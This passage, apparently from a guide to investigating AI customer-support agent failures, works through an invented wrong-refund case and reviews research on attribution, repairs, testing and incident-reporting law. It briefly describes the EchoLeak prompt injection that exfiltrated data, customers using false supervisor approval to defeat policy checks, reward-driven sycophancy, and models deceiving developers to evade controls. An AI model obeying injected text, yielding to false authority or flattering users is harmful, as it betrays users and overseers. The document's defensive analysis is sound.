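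Chenchen Zhang proves with a small example that transcripts alone may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. To adapt the example to customer support, suppose an agent hands half its customers over to a human because of a fraud flag that the transcripts omit, and every customer gets the right result. If the flagged customers needed the human and the others would have been fine either way, handing customers over helps on average. It hurts on average if the flagged customers didn't need a human and a human would have mishandled the rest. The transcripts are identical in both cases. The team can find out which is true only by restoring the original conditions and trying the other action, or by making further assumptions about how the agent chose.

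### Tests on failed runs

Credit scores might still help an investigator decide where to look, but a list of turns ranked by credit may change considerably when a team repeats its replays. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested this on household tasks in a text simulation. For each of 172 turns, the study ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated the procedure with fresh randomness, making 27,520 continuations in total. The two sets of results agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.736) but much less well on their order (0.330). The study could distinguish the effect from zero for only 3 of the 172 turns.

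The study then took 30 failed runs and used scores to choose a turn at which to try a different action. With a score adapted from a training method, the new action succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original one. The score's lead over choosing the turn at random was only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Trying another action helped, but 30 runs were too few to show whether turns chosen with the score were better than random ones.

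Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, apply a signal from training directly to failure attribution, without any replays. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with an earlier version of the same model. Let p₁ be the probability that the trained model assigns to an action and p₀ the probability that the earlier version assigns to it. If the trained model is optimal for its rewards and training limited how far it could move from the earlier version, then the action's advantage is

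A = β × log(p₁/p₀),

where β is a positive constant that reflects the strength of that limit. The researchers call this the progress advantage. An action that training made less likely gets a negative score.

The researchers scored the Who&When transcripts and took the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error. On transcripts from the hand-built system, the method came close to AgenTracer, a model trained for this task on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps. That is a good result for a method that needs no labelled failures, but the researchers describe the task as difficult even for AgenTracer. GPT-4o produced the original transcripts and smaller open models scored them, so a low score means that another model's training would discourage the action. The researchers also chose the best way to combine word scores for each task, which probably makes the results better than they would be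 on a new task.

Results on simulated customer service suggest that the progress advantage might be more useful for some tasks than others. The tests measured how often each method scored a successful conversation above a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over four models, the result on airline tasks was 0.78 for the progress advantage and 0.64 for a language model that only read the transcripts. On retail tasks, which include returns and exchanges, the progress advantage got 0.67 and the language model 0.82. The progress advantage also gave successful and failed retail conversations similar scores until near the end. In a case like the refund, it might therefore single out the payment and miss the earlier promise.

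Like the refund calculation, turn-by-turn credit misses fixed conditions. Oh and colleagues consider it a strength that the advantage leaves "all shared context already factored out", because this makes actions in easy and difficult situations comparable. But in an investigation, that shared context includes the system prompt and the missing approval check. The method also scores only the agent's words, so it can't identify an old record as the error. It requires access to both versions of the model, but few companies release both.

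The score also depends on what the model's training rewarded. Oh and colleagues assume that publicly released models are close to optimal for their rewards, and admit that outsiders can hardly test this. Even a perfectly trained model would be optimal only for those rewards, which may differ from the shop's policy. OpenAI believes that changes to its reward signals made GPT-4o too agreeable in April 2025. If a model's training had likewise favoured agreeable answers, "you qualify for a full refund" might get one of the highest scores in the conversation.

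## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

A team that knows what contributed to a failure still has to decide what to change, and any fix can worsen conversations that used to go well.

### The available repairs

The table compares six repairs for the invented refund case. The speeds are rough estimates for a small shop.

| Repair | Failures it can prevent | Speed and cost | Possible side effects |
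|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Those that depend on the edited text | Hours, very cheap | Changes to unrelated replies |
| Improve the order data | Those that begin with a wrong record, including mistakes by human staff | Weeks, and another team has to do it | Trouble for other software that uses the records |
| Require approval for refunds | Any wrong refund, whatever led to it | Days to build, then a cost for every review | Delays and wrongly refused refunds |
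| Change what history the agent keeps | Those in which an earlier mistake misleads a later step | Days | Loss of information the agent needs |
| Retrain the model | Habits that persist under different prompts | Weeks or months, if the operator can retrain it at all | Changes to any behaviour |
| Narrow the agent's task | Every failure in the part removed | Hours, then staff time for the work handed back | Longer waits for customers |

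Developers seem to fix few agent bugs by changing a prompt. In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) studied 930 bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums, and found that only 5–7% of the fixes changed a prompt. The most common fix on Stack Overflow was adding a missing operation; on GitHub, changing a parameter value; and on Hugging Face, changing an external resource, such as a login or a remote service.

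However, these were mostly faults in code. On Stack Overflow, crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by more than ten to one, and changing a prompt can't fix a crash caused by a new library version. People who solve a problem by rewording a prompt may also never post about it. The share of problems fixed by changing the prompt could be much higher among agents that run without errors but give customers wrong information.

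### Strong and weak repairs

Safety engineers commonly rank remedies by how much they rely on people doing the right thing every time. Removing the hazard ranks highest, then barriers and automatic controls, and finally rules, training and reminders, which hospitals often settle for. Adapted to the refund agent, the ranking might be:

1. Take the refund tool away from the agent and let staff issue refunds.
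2. Make the tool refuse to pay unless the order has a confirmed delivery date within 30 days.
3. Have a person or a second model approve each refund.
4. Give the agent a current order record.
5. Tell the agent in the prompt to confirm the delivery date first.

The prompt edit comes last because the model may not follow it, but how often that happens depends on the model. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested simulated airline support agents on 24 requests that the airline's policy required them to refuse. With the policy in the system prompt and no other safeguard, GPT-5.4 mini got 38% of these tasks right in all four attempts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 75%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96%. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) counted every breach of policy in a related test of two small open models. One broke the policy at least once in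 123 of 164 conversations, and the other in 151 of 163.

A prompt edit is therefore a much stronger fix for some models than for others, and it should rank higher as models get better at following instructions. It still won't be as reliable as a well-written rule in code, which works the same way whatever the model does. Bad instructions also become more dangerous when models follow them more closely. For example, a model that followed "When in doubt, favour the customer" more closely might pay more refunds that it shouldn't.

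Stronger repairs can fail differently, by blocking actions that the agent should take. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an existing set of coded rules that checks each tool call without access to the conversation. With Sonnet 4.6, it raised consistent success on the refusal tasks from 96% to 100%. But on 26 tasks where the agent should have acted, such as changing a booking, consistent success fell from 50% to 19%. The rules could not check, for instance, whether the customer had confirmed the change.

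PolicyGuard gives the conversation and the policy to a second model, which either approves the call or explains what is missing. With this check, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Sonnet all got every refusal task right in all four attempts, and none did worse on the other tasks. Asking GPT-5.4 to review its own calls, with the same policy and checklist, produced only a third of the overall gain. But the check barely helped in telecom support, where GPT-5.4 consistently got 8 of 88 refusal tasks right without it and 9 with it.

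Coded rules don't have to block so many good actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules for airline and retail support that improved compliance while preserving task success. A shop should therefore test its own rule on legitimate requests before deciding whether to use it.

### An approval check for the refund

In the invented case, deleting the prompt line lowers the failure rate from 0.60 to 0.30. Suppose the shop instead leaves the prompt and the order record alone and has a support worker approve each refund. If the worker stops nine in ten wrong refunds, the failure rate becomes

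0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06.

The approval check meets the shop's target of 0.10. Without it, meeting the target required repairing both the prompt and the record. A reader of the transcript would be more likely to blame the agent's promise or the old record, neither of which the check changes.

It also doesn't stop the agent from promising the customer a refund she won't get. In 54 of 100 replays, the agent would try to pay and the worker would refuse, usually after the agent had told her that she qualified. PolicyGuard has the same gap, because it checks tool calls and not what the agent tells the customer. The shop therefore has good reason to edit the prompt as well. If the worker caught the same share of the remaining wrong refunds, the two repairs together would lower the failure rate to 0.03 and the number of refused payments from 54 to 27.

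The worker also has to review good refunds. Suppose the agent tries to issue 1,000 refunds a month, of which 40 are wrong, and each wrong refund costs the shop $240. A review costs $3. Workers mistakenly refuse 2% of good refunds, and each mistake costs $50 in complaints and lost custom. With these invented figures, the monthly account is:

| Item | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stopped | 40 × 0.90 × $240 | +$8,640 |
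| Reviews | 1,000 × $3 | −$3,000 |
| Good refunds refused | 960 × 0.02 × $50 | −$960 |
| Total | | +$4,680 |

The check pays for itself if more than about 18 refunds in 1,000 are wrong. The shop needs to audit a random sample of real refunds to find the actual error rate, since its replays cover only one conversation.

Reviewing fewer refunds could also save money. The tool could pay a refund when the record shows delivery within the past 30 days, refuse it when the record shows an earlier delivery, and send it to a worker only when the record has no delivery date. If one in five refunds had no date, reviews would cost $600 a month instead of $3,000. But the tool would then rely on the same database as the agent, so a confirmed but incorrect date would lead to errors in both. Checking the date with the courier would avoid this.

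### Testing a pattern on every run

A repair is worth more if it prevents many failures, which a team cannot judge from one transcript. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that looks for patterns across a whole collection of runs:

1. Models acting as "scouts" read a sample of runs and propose explanations for the failures.
2. An "investigator" tests one explanation on every run. It records whether the pattern is present in each, then compares the successes with the failures.
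3. A coordinating model writes a report on the confirmed patterns, stating how common each one is, which runs contain it and how to fix it.

The second step shows whether a suspected flaw is just as common in successful runs. The refund shop could mark every conversation in which the agent discussed eligibility before it had a delivery date, then compare how often those conversations and the others ended in a wrong refund. The comparison would show only an association, so the shop should still replay some of the marked conversations without the early eligibility discussion.

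To see whether such reports help people, Manglik and colleagues gave twelve professional engineers 90 minutes each to improve a spreadsheet-editing agent by changing its prompts and code. Six received a report from Insights Generator and six got one from the strongest alternative, in which Claude Code used subagents to read the runs. None knew which system had written their report. Sixteen engineers did the same for an agent working on APEX-Agents, a set of longer professional tasks.

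| Version of the agent | Spreadsheet tasks | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 27.0% | 19.44% |
| Engineers with the alternative report | 43.2% (+16.2 points) | 18.40% (−1.04) |
| Engineers with Insights Generator | 57.4% (+30.4 points) | 20.49% (+1.05) |

The 14.2-point gap between the two groups on spreadsheets has a 95% interval from 3.6 to 24.8 points, so the better report probably helped. The gap is safer evidence than either group's gain over the unmodified agent, because the paper gives conflicting information about which model the spreadsheet study used. Everyone in a group read the same report, so another report from the same system might have done better or worse. No group worked without a report, so the study can't show how much the engineers would have achieved unaided. On the harder tasks, neither report made much difference.

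### Prompt edits that break something else

Manglik and colleagues also had Claude Code work by itself over several rounds to improve the spreadsheet agent. One version of this automated editor saw only the agent's source code, with no report and no records of runs. Its first round of edits raised the score on unseen tasks from 0.41 to 0.80, but its second lowered the score to 0.58.

The researchers traced the fall to a single line in the prompt. The editor had told the agent to write its best estimate whenever it was unsure of a value, because "an approximate value is better than a missing one." In 12 of the 13 new failures that the researchers counted, the agent had filled in a cell that should have been blank.

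A line in the prompt was the dominant cause of this regression. A team that blamed the line and deleted it would probably have been right, but the evidence is incomplete. A fall of 22 points on a test of about 100 tasks would require at least 22 new failures, so the count of 13 may cover only some of them. The researchers also don't report rerunning the agent with only that line removed.

The editor could also have avoided the damage without a report, by keeping whichever version scored best on a separate set of validation tasks. It would then have discarded the second round and stayed at 0.80. Under that rule, the editor with Insights Generator reports also scored 0.80, although it did better in a second trial, by 0.879 to 0.758. On APEX-Agents, under the same rule, an editor that read the raw records of runs solved 39 of 144 tasks. The editor with Insights Generator reports solved 28, slightly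 fewer than the unmodified agent's average.

Other researchers have counted how many tasks an edit fixes and how many it breaks. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, compared office agents' results with and without skills, which are sets of written instructions. *Trace2Skill* (2026) reports the results of a system adding corrections to an agent's instructions one at a time. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes an automated repair that should have made a local change but rewrote all 14 sections of a spreadsheet agent's instructions, cutting their length by 46%.

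| Change | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adding skills (Tank and Nama, 18 comparisons) | 553 | 324 |
| One correction (*Trace2Skill*) | 57 | 21 |
| Another correction (*Trace2Skill*) | 26 | 46 |
| Rewriting the instructions (*SkillEvoReg*) | 8 | 32 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since Tank and Nama ran each task only once with each set of skills, but chance is unlikely to explain 32 broken tasks against 8 fixed ones. Only 3 of their 18 comparisons showed a clear net gain after a correction for multiple testing.

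A rule that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two small, older models. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, met the requirements for answering questions from documents with citations in 26 of 30 cases without the rules, but in only 9 with them. Stricter instructions about the output format, however, helped both models extract data.

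Even an irrelevant instruction may affect an agent's output. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) studied an agent that scores how well a candidate fits a job. Adding an irrelevant category to a shared rules file raised the agent's scores by 0.17 on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31). None of its recommendations changed, so checking only the recommendations would have missed the effect. This is only modest evidence that the problem is common, because the experiment used twelve job descriptions and one model, and two other irrelevant changes had no detectable effect.

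### Putting limits on edits

Some repair systems wait for several similar failures before editing anything. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) describes one for a group of agents that identify emotions in short videos. Once an agent has made five errors of the same type, a model writes a short correction for that agent's prompt. The system then reruns the whole group on 60 held-out videos and keeps the correction only if the score does not fall.

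With the largest model the researchers tried, these corrections raised the score from 59.1 to 61.2. Without the held-out test, the score was 58.2, lower than with no corrections. The differences are small, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from rejecting bad edits. The test is lenient, because a correction that does nothing has at least an even chance of passing. *CineForge* (2026), a system for generating videos, has a similar rule but adds a margin to allow for chance when an edit could change the finished video.

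Waiting for five failures is sensible when each one does little harm. The refund shop would lose $1,200 while it waited, so it should require approval for refunds in the meantime.

Another way to limit an edit is to restrict which text it can change. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, the model that updates a prompt can only replace a passage, delete one or insert text after one. A program copies every other character unchanged. This prevents accidental rewrites like the one in *SkillEvoReg*, but an edit can still change the agent's behaviour in other situations, because the agent reads the whole prompt before every reply.

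*RESKILL* gives a weight to each of its explanations of a failure and chooses the edit that addresses the explanations with the greatest total weight. If the agent fails again, new explanations from that attempt gain weight in the next round. With three small models on simulated household and crafting tasks, the average success rate was 3.7 percentage points higher with this approach than with rewriting the instructions directly. But the system tests each edit only on the task that failed and accepts it after one success, so it could accept an edit that succeeded by luck or one that breaks other tasks.

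### Checking the repair

The first test is to replay the failed conversation with and without the repair. Suppose the refund shop has made its repairs and sees no wrong refunds in 60 replays. If the true failure rate were still 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or a little under one in twenty. Zero failures in 60 runs are therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 5%, but not that it is close to zero. In 1,000 similar conversations, a rate of 5% would still mean 50 wrong refunds and a loss of $12,000. A useful approximation is that the highest plausible rate after n clean runs is 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

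If the repair includes a human approver, the shop has to test that person separately. It could mix refunds it knows are wrong into the approver's normal work and count how many the approver accepts.

Replaying the failed conversation shows only whether the repair works in that conversation, so the team also has to test variations of it. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) describes a newly built support agent that passed all ten of its builder's tests but then failed about two-fifths of a held-out set, on parts of the policy that the ten tests did not cover. For the refund, the shop could test deliveries from 29, 30 and 31 days ago, other products, and records with a missing or incorrect date.

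Tests should also vary the customer's behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists several ways customers can talk an agent out of following policy, including emotional appeals, false claims of authority and threats to complain. Even a good safeguard may be vulnerable to these. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 consistently got all 24 refusal tasks right, but this fell to 21 when Kang and colleagues had customers falsely claim that a supervisor had approved the request.

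The team should then rerun conversations that used to go well. For the shop, these must include legitimate refunds, because an agent that refused every customer would pass all the tests for wrong refunds. Commey suggests a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. With 100 cases, a repair that broke 2% of good conversations would still go unnoticed about 13% of the time.

An overall pass rate can hide this kind of damage, so the team should count the conversations the repair fixed separately from those it broke. A single failure may be due to chance, so the team should replay that case before rejecting the repair. *CASPER* (2026) recommends looking for regressions in groups of similar cases, because a lower pass rate across, for example, all refund requests for damaged goods is more informative than one failure or a small drop in the overall rate.

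A fix that works today may fail when something else changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of tests and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change.

An approval check also needs its own log. When PolicyGuard blocks a tool call, it removes the attempt from the trajectory, so someone reading the conversation later would see only what the agent did next. Without a record of blocked refunds, the refund shop might conclude that the agent had improved and remove the check, even though the agent was still attempting those refunds.

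## Writing the incident report and deciding when to stop

People who took no part in an investigation use its report to decide what to change and what to fund. A later team may need to check whether the diagnosis was right. Both tasks depend on evidence that can disappear within hours of the failure.

### Saving the evidence

A team should copy the agent's prompt, settings and records before changing any of them, because a quick repair can overwrite the only copy. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) introduced guidance for providers of high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance warns against reconfiguring the components involved, overwriting datasets or modifying log files, any of which could make later analysis unreliable. If the agent is still paying out money, the team can copy everything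 first and then switch off the refund tool.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on what to keep. The table adapts its list to a support agent.

| What to save | Question the team can't answer without it |
|---|---|
| System prompt, exactly as sent | Did a line in the prompt contribute? |
| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Is a replay testing the same agent that failed? |
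| Tool descriptions and versions | Did a description mislead the agent? |
| Tool results, errors and the state of the records | Did the agent reason badly or receive bad data? |
| Full history, as the model received it | Was a fact missing from the input, or did the agent overlook it? |
| Recent changes to any of these | Did the failure begin with a release? |

In the invented refund case, suppose the shop saved only the messages between the agent and the customer, and the database corrected the order record the next day. An investigator who looked up the order would see a delivery date 41 days before the conversation. Without a record of what the agent's own lookup returned, the investigator would conclude that the agent had ignored that date, and would report a reasoning fault instead of a data fault.

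Outsiders also have limited information about EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might help a confused model, but a model that knowingly complied would need a different repair. To find out which happened, they would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the change logs. Even the written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

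An operator shouldn't rely on its model provider to keep these records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing under its agreements with some customers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) combines the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. It notes that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but that this period may end before anyone notices an attack that builds up slowly. Huo and colleagues advise indexing trajectories by task, date and outcome, and keeping them at least until a rollout is complete.

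Complete logs contain customers' personal data, so the shop should restrict access to them and put only the relevant extracts in the report.

### A format for the report

The following format is a synthesis of the methods described so far, not an established standard. It grades the evidence for each factor in one of three ways:

- **Observed:** the saved record shows that the factor was present, which does not establish that it mattered.
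- **Judged:** someone who read the transcript thinks that it mattered.
- **Tested:** changing the factor, or replaying from either side of it, changed the failure rate.

For the invented refund, the report might read as follows.

**What happened.** The agent refunded $240 for a coffee machine delivered 41 days earlier, past the 30-day limit. The order lookup had returned an old record with no delivery date.

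**Factors.**

| Factor | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old order record | Tested | Wrong refunds fell from 60 to 25 in 100 replays with a current record |
| "When in doubt, favour the customer" | Tested | Wrong refunds fell from 60 to 30 in 100 replays without the line |
| Promise at step 5 | Tested | 90 of 100 replays failed from just after the promise, against 60 from just before it |
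| No approval check on refunds | Observed | The tool paid at once; the effect of a check is an estimate |
| Vague question at step 2 | Judged | One of three readers marked it |

**Repairs chosen.** A support worker will approve every refund, and the support managers will delete the prompt line. The expected failure rate in this conversation is 0.03.

Three repairs were postponed or rejected. The database team will correct the order data, but this will take weeks. An automatic check of the delivery date would rely on the same faulty database. Taking the refund tool away from the agent would make every customer wait for staff.

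The shop can't yet explain why the agent still paid in 5 of 100 replays with the line deleted and the record current. It also doesn't know how many other customers received wrong refunds.

**Follow-up.** One month after the approvals begin, finance staff will check 300 randomly chosen refunds against the courier's delivery dates. If more than four are wrong, the investigation will reopen.

The limit of four comes from the monthly account used earlier, in which 4% of the agent's refunds were wrong. If the rate were still 4%, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 wrong refunds, and the probability of finding four or fewer would be less than 1%.

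A team can use the categories from Ezell and colleagues to check whether its list of factors is too narrow. They divide causes into system factors, such as the prompt and the code around the model; contextual factors, such as tools and the information they return; and cognitive errors, such as drawing a conclusion from too little information. They use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and do not assume that a model thinks like a person. In the refund case, the prompt line is a system factor, the old record is a contextual factor and the promise is a cognitive error. If a list contains only system factors, the team has probably looked only at what it can edit.

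An incident between people and agents may also have no single true account, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. The customer may have written "about a month" in good faith, while a support manager reads it as an attempt to get round the policy. The report should record such a disagreement if it affects the choice of repair.

### What a one-line report leaves out

A busy team might instead write, "Root cause: the prompt told the agent to favour the customer. Line removed." That line did contribute to the failure, and removing it was a good repair. But the report becomes a problem when someone else has to use it to make a decision.

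| Decision | With the one-line report | With the longer report |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the prompt line? | Yes | Yes, and expect about half as many failures in this conversation |
| Spend $3,000 a month on refund reviews? | It looks unnecessary | Probably, because the agent still pays in 30 of 100 replays without the line |
| Hurry the database repair? | The database team never hears about the problem | Yes, because the record matters about as much as the line |
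| Restore the line if customers complain about rude refusals? | No basis for deciding | Risky even with current records, because failures would rise from 5 to 25 in 100 replays before any approval check |

People will read a one-line summary, so a team can open the longer report with one, such as "An old order record and a lenient prompt led the agent to promise a refund, and nothing checked the payment."

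### When one cause is enough

Most failures don't deserve a page of tables. As a working rule, a one-cause report is enough if all of the following are true:

- The failure began soon after a known change.
- Undoing the change clearly removes the failure, compared with unedited replays.
- Undoing it does not harm other conversations.
- The failure did little damage.

Suppose the shop rewrites a tool description, and the agent starts quoting delivery times in hours instead of days. The agent makes the mistake in 58 of 60 replays with the new description and in none with the old one. The usual test conversations still pass, and nobody has lost money. In this case, one sentence that includes the replay results is a good incident report.

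An incident that caused severe harm warrants a longer investigation because a wrong diagnosis would do more damage. A recurrence also warrants one because it means the earlier diagnosis was incomplete or the earlier repair failed. If a review, test or approval should have caught the problem, investigators have at least two things to explain, the fault and why the check missed it. When there are several recent changes, timing is also a poor guide to the cause, as Anthropic found when three overlapping changes affected Claude Code.

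Automated tools can make a one-cause report look more certain than it is. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that traces a failure backwards through the logs of a team of agents and ranks the possible causes. In 550 synthetic failures, each with one planted bug, the program ranked the bug first 94.9% of the time. But 60% of the bugs were in the second or third step, and a version that used only a step's position still scored 87.3%. Wang argues that early mistakes matter more than later ones in deployed systems, which is plausible, but the test can't show whether an operator's failures follow the same pattern.

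The program missed 28 cases, 12 of which had several plausible causes. In one of these, a poor search query and an overly strict filter both contributed to the error. The benchmark was built around single causes, so operators should expect multiple causes more often in real failures. The benchmark also assumes accurate logs.

### When to stop investigating

An investigation can always find another factor. The following stopping rule is also a synthesis, with no standard behind it. Stop when two conditions hold:

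1. The tested repairs bring the failure rate below a level that the team chose in advance.
2. No plausible finding about the remaining factors would change the choice of repair.

The team should apply the first condition to a cautious estimate of the failure rate. In the invented case, the shop's level is 0.10. Suppose it slips 100 refunds that it knows are wrong into the approver's work, and the approver passes 10 of them. The true share could plausibly be as high as 18%. Without the prompt line, the agent paid in 30 of 100 replays, so its true rate could be as high as 0.40. The cautious estimate for both repairs together is

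0.40 × 0.18 ≈ 0.07,

which is below 0.10. With the approval check alone, the agent's true rate could be as high as 0.70, and the estimate is 0.70 × 0.18 ≈ 0.13. The check looked sufficient when the shop multiplied the average rates, but the cautious calculation supports making both repairs.

For the second condition, the team can compare the cost of another test with what it might save. Suppose that testing the vague question at step 2 would take $400 of staff time and has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to a repair that halves the remaining losses. With the approval check in place, about four wrong refunds a month still get through, costing $960. The expected saving is

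0.05 × $480 = $24 a month,

so the test would take about 17 months to pay for itself. Before the shop added the check, wrong refunds cost it $9,600 a month. The same test would then have had an expected saving of $240 a month and paid for itself in under two months. A factor can therefore be worth testing early in an investigation and not worth testing later.

The acceptable failure threshold is a judgement. Huo and colleagues report that developers use project-specific thresholds because no accepted standard exists for when an agent has been tested enough. A shop can at least base its threshold on how much money it is willing to lose.

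A more serious problem is that the rule favours adding barriers over understanding the failure. Once a person approves every refund, almost nothing the shop could learn about the agent's reasoning would change its choice of repair, so it might stop investigating before it finds the old order record. That record could also mislead the human staff, or another agent that has no approval check. A team should therefore report each suspected fault to whoever is responsible for that part of the system, even if the investigation ends without testing it. After severe harm, the team should also look for the same factors in its other systems before it ends the investigation.

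Some investigations have to end without meeting either condition. If nobody saved the lookup result, for example, the shop may never be able to test whether the old record mattered. It should list the record's role as unexplained instead of naming the most likely remaining candidate as the root cause.

### What the law requires

Laws in California and New York require developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

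| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to believe so reasonably |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model | The same |
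| Cause of the incident | Not required | Not required |
| New information | The developer may amend its report | The same |

The RAISE Act's reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the refund shop would have no duty to report under either. Nor would its incident qualify. A "critical safety incident" must be one of the following:

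- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. None of the product failures that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained appears to meet this definition.

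The public will learn little about causes from these reports. California accepts them confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. The state's first annual report on reviewed incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York will start publishing anonymised totals a year later.

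European rules go further. For the most capable general-purpose models, an incident report must include a root cause analysis, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failures of safeguards, so it can cover several causes despite its name. A separate duty, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers high-risk systems, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the main requirements for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

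### Pressure on the people who write reports

Short deadlines encourage people to name whatever cause they find first. Three days may be enough to run several hundred replays, but it is often too little time to learn why two departments each thought the other was checking refunds. California's and New York's reporting rules reduce this problem by not asking for a cause, so a developer can file the facts and investigate afterwards. But neither rule requires a developer to amend its report, so a mistaken early explanation could stay on file.

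Legal exposure encourages people to write less, or to look for causes elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage full reports. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the act drafted by the New York State Legislature also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, take this to mean that companies can qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. This right is fair when a third party did contribute to the harm, but it also gives a developer a reason to search hardest for causes outside the company.

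Employees may keep quiet about mistakes for fear of punishment. Many software teams hold "blameless" reviews, in which people explain what they did and what they knew at the time, and the group looks for changes to the system instead of someone to punish. European aviation has a related principle, "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but does not cover gross negligence. The EU's aviation rules combine this protection with compulsory reporting and remove identifying details from reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite these rules as evidence that reporting can be compulsory and still protect the people who report, and they suggest a similar approach for AI incidents.

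The shop can apply this by naming roles instead of people when it explains a decision, though each repair still needs a named owner. For example, "Support managers added the line to reduce complaints about rude refusals" explains the decision without singling out a person to punish.

The wish to clear a product of blame is harder to deal with. A company that sells an agent has an incentive to blame the customer's prompt, while the customer may prefer to blame the model. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have weak incentives to share some of their findings, and that outsiders can't check analyses kept inside the company. Grading the evidence helps. If a supplier writes that its model was not involved, the shop can ask for replays of the same conversation with a different model, and mark the claim as "judged" until it gets them.
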